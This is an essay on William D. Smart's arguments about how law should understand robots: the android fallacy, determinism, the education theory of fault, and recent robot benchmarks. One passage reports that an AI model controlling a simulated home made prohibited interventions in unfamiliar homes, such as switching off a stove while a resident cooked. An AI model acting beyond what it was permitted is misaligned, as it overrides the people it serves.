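# William D. Smart on how robots work and what regulation should take from it

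## Why Smart says lawmakers need to know how robots work

William D. Smart is a roboticist at Oregon State University. Most of his research concerns how people and robots work together and how machines can learn to act from experience, and he is particularly interested in robots that assist people with severe motor disabilities. Since 2012 he has also written about law and regulation. He argues that lawyers and legislators will make rules for robots whether or not they understand the machines, and that the rules are likely to go wrong unless roboticists explain plainly and accurately what robots can sense, compute and do.

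Smart studied at Dundee, Edinburgh and Brown University, where he finished a doctorate in computer science in 2002. Oregon State University's *Bill Smart* lists him as a professor and as associate director for academics of the university's robotics institute. He taught for 11 years at Washington University in St. Louis before moving to Oregon in 2012 with the roboticist Cindy Grimm, according to Oregon State University's *Our History*. In 2010–11 he spent a 15-month sabbatical at the robotics company Willow Garage, where, according to O'Reilly's *William Smart*, he developed software for the company's PR2 robot. He has co-written most of his legal work. He wrote with Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, on how lawmakers should picture robots, with Grimm and the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog on a theory of fault for autonomous systems, and with Matthew Rueben on privacy.

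Much of this work appeared at We Robot, an annual conference on law and policy for robots. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, founded it in 2012 to get people who build robots talking with people who shape the law around them. The Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun* (2012) reported that he told the first meeting that cyberlaw, the law of the internet, had begun too late. The hope was that robot law could start in time. Richards and Smart gave the meeting's first paper, on April 21, 2012. The paper grew into the opening chapter of *Robot Law*, a 2016 collection that Froomkin edited with the law professors Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr. Legal scholars still use the chapter. For example, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), on legal personality for AI, cites its warning against treating robots as people.

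### What counts as a robot

A robot has sensors, software and motors. The sensors turn physical quantities such as light, distance or pressure into numbers. The software uses those numbers, and anything it has stored from earlier readings, to compute a command. The motors carry out the command, moving the robot or something near it. The sensors then take new readings and the cycle repeats, usually many times a second. In a simple robot vacuum cleaner, the sensor might be a switch behind the bumper. When the machine touches a chair leg, the switch closes, the program selects a turn, and the wheels carry it out. A self-driving car runs the same cycle with cameras and much more computation.

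Richards and Smart (2016), in *How should the law think about robots?*, wanted a definition that a statute could use. They define a robot as a constructed system that shows "both physical and mental agency" but is not biologically alive. Physical agency means that the system acts on the material world. Mental agency means, roughly, that it appears to choose what to do, though they add that this appearance comes from a program. Robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars both meet the definition.

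Richards and Smart's definition of a robot excludes a program with no body, however clever it is. Smart gave the reason at the 2012 conference: "My iPad can't stab me in my bed." The definition also excludes the hard case, software that has no motors but still does things in the world, such as a high-speed trading program that moves real money with nobody approving each trade. Calo, who teaches law at the University of Washington, uses a looser definition in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), a Brookings policy paper. He says a robot senses, processes and acts upon the world "physically, or at least directly", and he is willing to call trading algorithms "market robots".

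There is a decent legal reason to require that a robot have a body. Calo points out that if a word processor freezes and destroys a document, the user generally cannot sue the maker, because of a rule called the economic loss doctrine. The rule does not protect the maker when a glitch injures someone. Requiring a body therefore follows a distinction that American courts already make, but the requirement has become more awkward. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying robots and AI agents for regulation, discusses care robots for the elderly alongside software agents that negotiate contracts for their principals. A law built on Richards and Smart's definition would cover the care robot but not the agent.

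### The argument from metaphor

In *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) told their fellow roboticists that legislation will follow as robots enter everyday life, and that it will mostly be written by lawyers rather than technologists. Those lawyers will rely on their own understanding of what a robot is and what it can do. Lawyers deal with an unfamiliar thing by comparing it to a familiar one that existing law covers, and the comparison they choose determines which rules carry over. Roboticists who talk to lawmakers therefore need to be careful about the comparisons they offer, since a loose one may end up in a statute.

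Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in America, is a good example of why lawmakers need to know how robots work. The legislature defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence substitutes for a human operator in any respect. As Calo recounts, commentators pointed out that a crash-avoidance system does this whenever it brakes for a sudden obstacle. The definition would have put heavy obligations on cars already on sale, and Nevada had to repeal and replace it. The drafters evidently did not have in mind what ordinary cars could do.

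Richards and Smart used the history of wiretapping to show how a metaphor can shape a legal rule. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court had to decide whether federal agents had searched a bootlegger when they tapped his telephone lines from the street and from the basement of an office building, without entering his property. Chief Justice Taft thought of a search as a physical intrusion. He reasoned that the wires outside the house were no more part of it than the highways along which they ran, so there had been no search because no one had entered. Justice Brandeis, in dissent, compared a telephone call to a sealed letter, which the government could not open without a warrant even after it had left the sender's house. By that comparison,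 the tap was a search. The Court did not drop the requirement of physical intrusion until 1967, in *Katz v. United States*, where agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. The test then became whether a person could reasonably expect privacy.

So one comparison left telephone calls without constitutional protection for 39 years, and another, available from the start, would have protected them. This strongly supports the claim that metaphors shape rules, but it gives less support to the claim that lawmakers need to know how the technology works. Taft and Brandeis agreed about the engineering, and Taft's opinion correctly describes where the agents attached their wires. They disagreed about what a telephone call was like, and a telephone engineer's explanation would probably not have changed either judge's mind. Smart's argument needs both the Nevada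 law, a failure of technical knowledge, and *Olmstead*, a failure of analogy, and it isn't obvious that teaching lawmakers how the technology works would prevent both kinds of failure.

Choosing what to compare robots to already raises odd questions. People at the first We Robot conference discussed a household robot that the police have reprogrammed to ask its owner an incriminating question and relay the answer. One can liken this to turning a drug dealer into an informant or to tampering with someone's property, and each comparison raises different constitutional protections. In a more realistic case, some critics hold that the US Food and Drug Administration approved surgical robots too quickly because it likened them to laparoscopic surgery, in which a surgeon works with instruments through small incisions. Calo notes that the malpractice suits seem to arise from the differences between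 the two. When a robot glitches, the team has to switch to manual operation, and the patient spends longer under anesthetic.

Roboticists themselves use some of the worst metaphors for robots. In a passage that Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* reproduced, Richards and Smart observed that even people in research laboratories call cameras "eyes", describe robots as "scared" of obstacles and say a robot needs to "think" about its next move. This shorthand is harmless among colleagues, but in front of a legislative committee it encourages what Richards and Smart call the android fallacy, the mistake of treating robots as if they were people.

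Herbert Burkert, who reviewed the paper in 2014 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, noted that it neither discusses particular legal implications nor lists the problems that robots might raise. He counted this in its favor, because the authors had stopped to examine the choice of metaphor before anyone had made it. That seems fair for 2012, but the paper warns lawmakers against one bad comparison without working out what a better one would imply for each problem.

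At the 2012 meeting, Smart said robots are "always going to be tools" and was wary of thinking of them as anything other than "a really, really fancy hammer". But the hammer is also a metaphor, and it implies rules about responsibility: the user is responsible for how it is used, and the maker for defects such as a loose head. *Beyond Tools and Persons* explicitly objects to the tool comparison. When elderly patients become attached to care robots, or children treat AI tutors as trusted mentors, the paper argues, calling the system a tool hides facts that regulators need and that product liability cannot address. It does not recommend making AI systems legal persons either, because companies could use that status to avoid responsibility. Smart could answer that a tool people grow attached to is still a tool, and that a legislature can regulate the attachment directly as a known effect of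 the product on its users. But lawmakers can do this only if they have learned about the effect, and comparing robots to hammers would not suggest it to them.

### Teaching each other

Smart wants lawyers and roboticists to learn from each other, and he began by trying to measure what they didn't know. At We Robot 2013, held at Stanford Law School that April, he invited participants to answer questions on the basics of robotics and some of the legal issues around it. They identified themselves as roboticists, legal scholars, policy scholars or "other" and gave some demographic information. He presented the analysis at the 2016 conference as *What do We Really Know About Robots and the Law?*, with Ian Kerr as discussant. His summary was that "none of us knows as much as we think we do", lawyers and roboticists alike. He hoped to scare everyone a little and then suggest ways the fields could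 teach each other, so that when they caricatured one another's expertise they would be "at least 80% right".

The people surveyed had chosen to attend a conference on robots and law, so they were presumably better informed than most of their colleagues and far better informed than a typical state legislator. If they overrated their knowledge, the gap between what people think they know and what they actually know is probably larger outside that group. However, the survey did not cover legislators or judges, whom the argument is about.

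Smart put the remedy into practice at the same 2016 conference, where he ran a workshop called *The Robot Revolution has been Rescheduled (until we can debug the sensors)* for people from other fields. The plan was to build a complete mobile robot during the session, give it a simple task and laugh when it failed, then try to trick a robotic speed camera into not issuing a ticket. Hartzog offered a companion workshop on the legal aspects of robotics.

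A National Science Foundation grant to Grimm, Smart, Ross Sowell of Rhodes College and Ruth West of the University of North Texas funded a larger effort. In *Crafting Quality Law and Policy for Robotics*, Grimm, Smart and colleagues (2021) start from the observation that lawmakers and policy experts often have little technical background, which makes it hard for them to write rules that are both feasible and comprehensive. Their running example is sidewalk delivery robots. In slides from the project's second year, they complain that current legislation mainly covers the size and weight of these machines and includes little on safety, privacy or liability. They also criticize roboticists for exaggerating the human likeness of their machines, sometimes to help a lay audience and sometimes to sell a product, and for making early design decisions without knowing that these can increase their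 liability or delay regulatory approval.

The project described in the slides aims to help people reason properly about what robots can do and how they fail. The team conjectures that this doesn't require a deep understanding of the underlying mechanisms. A driver, for example, needs to know that brakes take longer to stop a car on a wet road, but not how the hydraulics work. The project is explicitly "NOT" meant to teach lawyers how the technology works, which may surprise readers who take Smart's argument at face value. One of the team's interactive exercises shows how a robot detects objects in images and lets people see detection fail because of poor lighting, an awkward angle, distance, clutter or a partly hidden object. Another covers navigation in a hospital.

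The method has three parts. Hands-on exercises build on technology that people already use, such as phone maps. Stories from court history teach roboticists the basics of tort law, the law of who must pay for harm. A format modeled on case law lets both groups combine different policies with different technologies and discuss what would happen. The team planned to measure whether people could correctly judge a robot's abilities and failures in new cases, and to compare an in-person exercise with a web page and video. They also proposed to test whether word choice matters, for instance whether people who read that a robot "detects" a pedestrian attribute less of a mind to it than people who read that it "sees" one. This would test Smart and Richards's argument about metaphor, and a positive result would be the most direct evidence for it.

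However, the poster and slides report no results, so the remedy is plausible but not yet shown to work. The project came closest to lawmaking in a case study linked to the British Columbia Law Institute's work on AI and tort law. For that study, the team drew diagrams of how robot and AI systems fit together and how design decisions affect them.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which examines social robots and informed consent, raises doubt about whether education is enough. People may know what a robot is and still not treat it accordingly. The paper is about users who are in a room with a machine built to seem friendly. The doubt is weaker for legislators, who work at a greater distance and have drafts, staff and time. It is stronger for a judge or jury watching a video of a robot that appears to hesitate.

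### Calo's commission

Calo accepts much of the same diagnosis and proposes a permanent Federal Robotics Commission. His Brookings paper opens with the Toyota investigation of 2010–11. Drivers had reported that their cars accelerated without warning, and Congress wanted to know whether software was to blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency responsible, could not tell, so it asked NASA, whose engineers reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic cause. Agencies cannot call on NASA every time, so Calo's commission would have a handful of engineers and computer scientists working with experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers at every level, bring industry and academics together, and file briefs in court cases centered on complicated software and hardware. It would not write or enforce rules, at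 least at first. Calo credits Hartzog, Smart's co-author, with helping to inspire the idea.

Smart concedes that existing bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the White House science office, could do this work. But he worries that expertise spread over many agencies stays fragmented, so that what one agency learns about drones never reaches another dealing with driverless cars.

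Two years later, in *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) drew nine case studies from half a century of court decisions. Courts had to decide whether a robot counts as something "animate" for import tariffs, whether robots can "perform" for a tax on performance halls, and whether a salvage crew "possesses" a wreck it has visited only with an unmanned submarine. Judges also use "robotic" figuratively, to describe witnesses who should not be trusted and people under another's control, who may escape punishment. Calo concluded that jurists on the whole hold "poor, increasingly outdated views about robots", and that these views lead to questionable or contradictory results.

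Smart worries that lawmakers will see too much of a person in the machine. Judges who use robots as figures of speech make a different error, treating the robot as a mindless automaton. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo says that judges will have to revisit the idea that robots are incapable of discretion, because present machines increasingly exercise it and act in ways that are hard to predict. A judge who took Smart's comparison of a robot to a fancy hammer literally would hold something close to the view that Calo wants judges to drop, although Smart's fuller account of autonomy is subtler. A program of mutual education has to settle what to teach, and Smart and Calo, two of the people best placed to teach it, emphasize different things.

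A commission can do things that workshops can't. It can spend months on one car's software, keep what it learned for the next case, and appear before a court as a neutral party when both sides have hired experts. Watching a small robot fail at a simple task doesn't equip a judge to evaluate Toyota's throttle code. But education reaches people whom an advisory body would reach late or never. It can change how engineers describe their machines and what they build, before any rule exists. It can also reach the state and city lawmakers who write the sidewalk-robot rules and may not think to ask Washington for advice. And a commission that only advises depends on someone noticing that there is a question to ask. Nevada's legislators could have asked any automotive engineer whether their definition covered cars already on the road, but they would have needed to know a little about those cars to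 see that the question was worth asking.

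## What a robot's autonomy is and is not

Smart and Richards say people commit the android fallacy whenever they think a robot, however sophisticated, is more than a deterministic machine. Their chapter in *Robot Law* uses the term more narrowly, for the idea that robots are "just like people" and that a human-looking robot differs in some important way from other robots. A legislature would make the narrower mistake if it set different liability rules for a humanoid warehouse robot and a wheeled one that did the same job with the same software. In the passage that Slashdot reproduced, Richards and Smart call it a grave mistake to legislate for a robot's form rather than its function. Burkert's Jotwell review says designers would benefit from this mistake, because the more human a robot looks, the more readily people credit it with free will and the less responsibility stays with its designers.

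Smart views robots as tools. According to the Open Rights Group, he compared them to a fancy hammer in 2012 and said that even sophisticated and autonomous robots are "always going to be toasters". He and Richards were more careful in print, writing that robots "are, and for many years will remain, tools", a forecast that later machines could prove wrong.

### What determinism proves

The tool view combines three claims. Robots are deterministic, so the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output. Robots lack moral agency, so they cannot deserve blame. And the law should treat robots as tools, which leaves all rights and duties with the people who build, sell and use them.

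Determinism does not show that a robot lacks moral agency. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for what they do even if physics fixed it in advance, and if they are right, determinism alone doesn't disqualify a robot. Randomness wouldn't help a robot qualify either. A vacuum cleaner that picks its turns with a random-number generator is no more blameworthy than one that follows a fixed pattern. The better reason to deny that present robots are moral agents is that they don't seem to understand what they do or why it might be wrong.

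A robot's lack of moral agency also doesn't settle how the law should treat it. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations, trusts and states all have legal agency without being conscious. The law can also treat something as a mere thing even if it behaves erratically. For example, a person who lights a firework is legally responsible for it wherever it flies.

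In Smart's argument, determinism only explains why a robot can seem to act on a whim. Richards and Smart observe that a robot "will never see exactly the same input twice". A half-degree difference in temperature or a slight change in the light changes the robot's input, even if a person in the room wouldn't notice it. The robot then behaves differently in what looks like the same situation, and onlookers mistake this for free will. Knowing the cause removes one bad reason for thinking the robot has a mind. The rule that law should treat robots as tools still needs a separate argument about which assignment of duties works best.

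### Why a deterministic robot surprises its makers

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, start from the premise that robots are deterministic and ask why they are still unpredictable. Part of their answer is that a robot usually runs several programs at once, all responding to sensor data, and that people make assumptions about the world that aren't built into the robot. In February 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea drove over the hair of a woman asleep on the floor and sucked it in, and paramedics had to help her. Every component could have worked as intended. The robot presumably did not register hair as an obstacle, and its designers may never have considered people who sleep on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas.

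Sensors are the deeper problem. A camera only measures the light that reaches it, with small errors, and has no detector for "person" or "shirt". Smart and his co-authors imagine a program that looks for a human in a red shirt. The camera gives it a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value that typically runs from 0 to 255. In their example, the program finds a cluster of 216 pixels with red values from 234 to 245, green values from 32 to 234 and blue values from 126 to 201. It then has to decide whether the cluster is a shirt, an apple or something new.

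If a programmer defined "shirt red" by those ranges, 12 × 203 × 76 combinations, or about 185,000 colors, would qualify. They would include a strong pink (240, 40, 130) and a pale cream (240, 230, 200), but not fire-engine red (240, 40, 40), which has too little blue. A pixel whose red value dropped from 234 to 233 would be rejected just as a blue one would, although no human eye could see the difference. The size of the cluster doesn't show whether it is a shirt either, because an apple 8 centimeters wide and one meter away spans as many pixels as a shirt 48 centimeters wide and six meters away.

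People rarely confuse shirts with apples because they know that shirts are made of cloth and wrap around torsos, while apples are small and grow on trees. A developer can partly teach a learning program the difference by showing it many pictures of red apples labeled "not human". The program can then separate apples from shirts in images that are like its training images, "for a very complicated definition of 'like'", as Smart and colleagues put it. Developers could confine the robot to cases they have checked, but the more tightly they control its behavior in those cases, the less useful it becomes in others.

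### Two thermostats

A robot's predictability also depends on the mathematics that connects its sensors to its motors. Control theory, the engineering of self-regulating systems, can guarantee that small changes in a sensor reading produce predictable changes in behavior over a stated range. Smart and colleagues give the example of a home thermostat, where a small turn produces a small surge of heat and a large turn produces a bigger one. Three parameters are enough to model that system. If a deep neural network with millions of parameters ran the heating, they write, there would be "no way to predict the effects of a small change" in the setting unless someone had seen that exact change before.

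Taken literally, this is wrong because the network is deterministic. Anyone with a copy of it can enter the new setting and see the result before connecting it to a furnace. If the network uses only the setting and the room temperature, a laptop could even test every combination in seconds. From 50 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit in half-degree steps, each input has 81 values, which makes 6,561 combinations. Testing every combination isn't feasible for robots with cameras. The cluster of 216 pixels alone contains 648 numbers, which can take more than 10^1,560 different combinations of values.

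For inputs that nobody has tried, a mathematical bound can sometimes limit the surprise. Write *f(x)* for the network's output at input *x*. If there is a number *L* such that

|*f(x)* − *f(y)*| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *y*|

for every pair of inputs, the output can never change more than *L* times as fast as the input. Say the output is furnace power as a percentage of the maximum, and *L* is 3 per degree. Then turning the dial by half a degree changes the power by at most 1.5 percentage points, whether or not anyone has tested that setting.

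For the convolutional networks that Smart and colleagues mention, an engineer can calculate a valid *L* by working out how much each layer can enlarge a difference and multiplying the results, but the product can quickly become too large to be useful. Ten layers that each at most double a difference give an *L* of 1,024, which would allow a half-degree change to move the power by 512 points on a furnace that only goes from 0 to 100. The network's true worst case may be much smaller, since successive layers seldom enlarge the same difference as much as they can, but it is hard to find for a large network. Engineers can force *L* down during training, which usually limits what the network can learn, or put a simple limiter between the network and the furnace.

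The comparison also makes thermostats seem to respond more smoothly than many do. A basic thermostat is a switch, so a change of a hundredth of a degree can take the furnace from off to fully on. People can still predict what it will do because it has one threshold, which the dial shows. A neural network may have a great many points where a small change in input matters, and nobody knows where they are. This describes the problem better than the paper does, and it applies to any large network.

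The claim that robot software is deterministic also needs qualifying. Many current robot policies (a policy is the program that turns observations into movements) start from random numbers and refine them into a motion, so two runs on an identical image can differ. Rounding can also make runs differ, because a computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can get a slightly different total, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which of two nearly equal options the robot chooses. The software could still be called deterministic if the random numbers and the order of operations were counted as part of the machine's internal state, but the same would then be true of nearly every computer, and the claim would be of little use to a lawmaker.

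### Objections to the tool view

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, agrees with Smart that robots have no minds. He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests a decision, and thinks little is gained "by pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent". He prefers "emergence", meaning that simple low-level rules combine into useful behavior nobody specified, as in an ant colony. One of his examples is an algorithm that reportedly produced a patentable toothbrush design for Gillette.

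Calo objects to classing robots as tools. The law broadly divides the world into people and tools. When a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window, courts ask about the owner's safety practices, and when a man jumps out, they ask whether he was acting within the scope of his job. A robot that finds its own way to do a task fits neither category well. Negligence law depends on what a defendant should have foreseen, but people buy emergent systems partly because those systems do things their designers did not foresee.

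Smart's later work concedes much of this. The 2021 paper quotes Calo on emergence, counts unpredictability among the great virtues of complex automated systems, and says that determining a robot's behavior is more like coaching than direct control, which doesn't describe how people use a simple tool like a hammer. The tool view survives only as a rule that responsibility should end up with people, and emergence doesn't refute it.

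An emergent failure can still result from a human choice. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on simulated chores, where a robot policy learns from recordings of human operators. The 2025 version often stopped before it had finished a task. No one had programmed or expected this, but the team traced many of the errors to the ends of the recordings, where operators had kept moving after the task was done. For 2026, the team cut each recording at the moment of success.

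In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, objects to looking for the "essential qualities" of a technology. He notes that thirty years earlier people might have said the essence of a cell phone was making calls away from home. In his view, what matters about a machine depends on how people use it and on the law already in place. Even emergence interests lawyers only because existing doctrine has no easy answer to it. He expects people to substitute robots for living things, but only for some purposes, and often opportunistically. An owner might want a robotic cat to count as a companion when a landlord bans pets and as an appliance when it breaks under warranty. This is a good argument against the claim that robots are "always going to be tools", but it does little to weaken Smart's advice to legislate for function, which Balkin could probably accept.

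Goding and Tranter (2023), in *The Robot and Human Futures*, argue that the problem goes beyond the android fallacy, because legal scholars have inherited from science fiction a picture of robots as distinct bodies, separate from the humans who use them or are harmed by them. A lawyer can stop thinking of robots as people and still hold that picture. Their counterexamples include a delivery rider who is one part of a combination of bicycle, person, phone and platform, and a car in which driver and software share the driving. These examples weaken the hammer comparison, since a hammer has one user at a time and no connection to a company's servers. But their evidence is the definitions, examples and wording that scholars choose, which establishes a habit of thought without showing that it has produced a bad rule. A court hearing an injured pedestrian's claim would have to separate the rider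 from the platform anyway, to work out who owed what.

### Legal personality

No AI or other autonomous system has yet received legal personhood, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, distinguishes two arguments for granting it. The inherent argument is that the system deserves recognition, as a human being does. The instrumental argument is only that recognition would be convenient, as it is for corporations. Chesterman finds neither sufficient for now, and concludes that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should presently refrain. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, and a victim could not collect them from a car that owned nothing.

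Pointing out the android fallacy answers the inherent case, at least when that case rests on a robot's looks or conversation. In his earlier chapter *I, Robot?* (2024), Chesterman argues that fictional images of humanoid machines with human-level intellect distort much of the debate. But pointing out the fallacy does not answer an instrumental case, which does not assume that the machine has a mind.

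*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes such a case for a software agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its creator has died, which may leave nobody to sue. Maritime law already lets the authorities arrest a ship and a claimant sue it, and the paper suggests that courts could likewise seize the agent's money or halt its software. A ship is surely a tool, so a tool can have some legal standing of its own. *Beyond Tools and Persons* also describes proposals to impose legal duties on capable AI agents without making them persons. The best reason to treat most robots as tools is that, like a vacuum cleaner, they have a buyer and a seller who can be sued.

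### Robots in 2026

In 2021 Smart and colleagues wrote that a robot could match people at recognizing objects only if programmers encoded all of our background knowledge about the world. They called this "simply impossible" because there is too much of this knowledge, it is inconsistent, and people struggle to put it into words. Encoding it by hand is still impossible. But vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of images and text, learn much of this knowledge without programmers encoding it, and engineers now use them to run robots.

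*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports a test on a real robot. π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, put a doll in a basket in five out of five trials. When asked instead for the thing a child sleeps with, it failed all five. Pigey, the paper's own system, succeeded every time with both requests. Across four such indirect requests, including ones for an ingredient for ratatouille and something to fix a mug, π0.5 succeeded in 0 of 20 trials and Pigey in all 20. The test was small, but it shows that acting on indirect requests is not impossible for a robot.

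Robots' common sense is still patchy, though. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several generalist robot policies, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any of its tasks. The best general-purpose AI models also have trouble controlling bodies. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation runs and Anthropic's Fable in 45. In eight episodes where the task was to sit down, Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the target in seven, and in seven it came within 20 centimeters and tried to sit, but it never succeeded.

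Smart's warning about small differences in input has held up better than his example of lighting. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in lighting lowered π0.5's performance by only 0.8 percentage points. Moving the camera does much more harm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that models were most vulnerable to changes in camera viewpoint and in the robot's starting position. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on the same kinds of disturbance, and they averaged 58% success with a changed camera and 60% with a changed starting position. The paper's explanation is that new lighting alters how things look, while a new viewpoint alters how positions in the image relate to where the arm has to go. The effect also appears on real robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026),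 a robot placed headphones on a stand in only 5 of 30 attempts when the camera was in a position absent from its training, and a method designed to fix the problem raised that to 14.

Small errors in movement can also grow. According to *RobustVLA* (2025), this happens because a slight miscalibration or delay takes the robot off its intended path, and the human demonstrations it learned from rarely show how to recover.

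The Korean vacuum cleaner has a modern counterpart in *HomeLoop* (2026), which put AI models in charge of a robot and connected devices in simulated homes. Google's Gemma passed 42% of the tasks in ten new homes, compared with the 60% expected from its results on the same tasks in the main test house. It made no prohibited interventions in the main house, but made them in 15 episodes in the new homes. In seven of the eight episodes that included a resident cooking, it switched off the stove.

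Lawmakers can now underrate robots as well as overrate them. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), success at stacking bowls in unfamiliar layouts rose from 0 to 86% after an improvement procedure. Success at inserting a key rose from 0 to only 18%, and putting away a laptop and headphones stayed at 0. A law that excused manufacturers because robots cannot draw on everyday knowledge would have seemed well informed in 2021, but it would now excuse failures that manufacturers could avoid. Comparing robots to hammers encourages this mistake, because nobody expects a hammer to take account of a person cooking.

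It is also risky to infer one ability from another. A robot that can pick out the ingredient for ratatouille may fail to pick it up after moving a step to the left, though a person would still manage it. A good demonstration or a silly failure is therefore only weak evidence of how competent a robot is in general. A rule that requires recent test results for a particular task, in conditions like those where the robot will work, should stay useful longer than one that relies on a list of what robots can and cannot do.

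## Fault as a failure to test and to explain

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, explain that American courts judge reasonable care by comparing the risk with the burden of guarding against it. Lawyers often write the condition for negligence as *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a $5,000 safety guard would remove a 1-in-100 chance of a $1 million injury, leaving it off is negligent, because the expected loss of $10,000 exceeds the cost of the guard. The builder of an autonomous system often can't estimate *P*, because sensors and learned models make the machine do things that nobody predicted.

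Smart and colleagues argue that courts should look for fault in how much developers test a robot and what they tell other people about its limits. Developers have a great deal of control over both, but limited control over what the robot does in a new situation. If fault depended on foreseeing the robot's exact behavior, developers would seem not to be at fault for behavior they could not have foreseen, and the victim would bear the loss. Foreseeability is easier to judge when the question is which conditions developers should have tested. Anyone can foresee that there will be full moons, even if nobody can say what a person detector will do under one.

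The theory has two versions. The earlier one, from a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, gives engineers a way to document a good-faith effort. It assumes that the developer is ethical and wants to build a safe system. The 2021 article is written for courts and lawmakers, who can't assume that. Both versions involve the developers who build the low-level technology, the procurers who assemble it into a system for some purpose, and the end-users. For a warehouse security robot, these might be a firm that writes person-detection software, a firm that sells patrol robots, and the warehouse.

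Smart and his co-authors distinguish four failures and illustrate them with the crash that killed Joshua Brown on May 7, 2016, while his Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. By their account, Brown was watching a movie and the car's sensor system mistook a truck for a cloud.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Illustration from the 2016 crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic | The system misidentifies something in the world | It takes a truck for a cloud |
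| Semantic | The software does not capture what people meant | The goal of detecting anything the car might hit does not make it into the code |
| Testing | A necessary test is missing or invalid | Nobody tests white objects lit from behind |
| Warning | Users do not learn of a danger they could avoid | Nobody tells the driver that the sensors can't cope with the sun in certain positions |

Syntactic and semantic failures are errors in the machine, whereas failures to test and to warn are omissions by people. The article blurs this distinction by defining a syntactic failure in one place as a misidentification and in another as the developer's failure to tell the procurer that misidentifications can happen. Only the failure to tell could be a fault in the legal sense, since no developer can prevent every misidentification.

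### A security robot on patrol

Suppose a warehouse owner wants a robot to patrol at night and to approach and question anyone it sees after business hours. A human guard would need little more explanation. The guard knows to ignore someone seen through the window walking down the street, and not to question an employee again after checking that she is allowed in. People also judge how close to approach without thinking, but for a robot that distance has to be specified in the software, and a distance that suits Americans may not suit people in Japan.

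Grimm and colleagues listed each noun and verb in the instructions for a similar factory robot next to its implementation. A "person" is a person-shaped blob in an infrared camera image. "Equipment" is an obstacle, other than a wall, that a laser detects at knee height. To "confront" someone is to move within three feet and ask for a pass. The pass is a radio tag that the robot can detect from ten feet away.

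The list exposes mistakes before anyone builds the robot. For example, nothing in it stops the robot from confronting the same person repeatedly, so the procurer has to add another verb, "track". The developer has to disclose that the laser has trouble with tall, skinny objects and bright daylight. The procurer can then promise to keep such objects in containers, or the developer can add a vertical laser.

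The 2021 article derives four duties from exchanges like these. Developers must tell procurers how the sensors may misidentify things. Procurers must state precisely what they want the robot to do and under what conditions it will work. Developers must then explain how they turned those requirements into algorithms, and where the result may fail. For the passer-by outside the window, they would explain that the robot detects a person and then checks whether that person is beyond the wall on its map, so it will make mistakes if its estimate of its own position is wrong. Finally, procurers must tell end-users where the system is safe to use and warn them of dangers they can reasonably avoid.

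To get test data, Smart and colleagues would have the robot follow a human guard around for a few nights, recording what its sensors pick up. When the guard sees someone suspicious, he presses a button on the robot and walks over to confront the person. The developers later run their software on the recordings and check that the robot would approach the same people and leave everyone else alone.

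If every recording comes from a moonless Friday night with few people around, the robot may fail on a Monday with a full moon, when the light changes the colors in the images and may confuse the person detector. The detector may also fail on a group of people, or it may detect each person correctly while the rest of the software fails to determine that the robot has to question them one by one. If the test data includes groups only on moonless nights, the robot may still fail on a group in moonlight. The factory robot's specification lists three poses (vertical, prone and sitting) and two levels of indoor lighting. With a full moon or none, and one person or several, that already makes 24 combinations, and a guard would encounter only a few of them in a week.

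The guard would probably also meet no intruders, because most warehouses are rarely burgled. The developers would have to stage burglaries, and people pretending to be burglars may not move as burglars do. The developers also treat the guard's decisions as correct, so if he tends to stop Black workers and wave white ones through, a robot that does the same will pass the test.

Grimm and colleagues suggest counting an 80% detection rate as success in one of their scenarios, in which an intruder enters, tries to steal something and leaves. In a test with ten staged intruders, a robot whose true detection rate is only 60% would still have about a one-in-six chance of catching at least eight. Even a robot that does reach 80% misses one intruder in five, so a single missed burglar is weak evidence that anyone was at fault.

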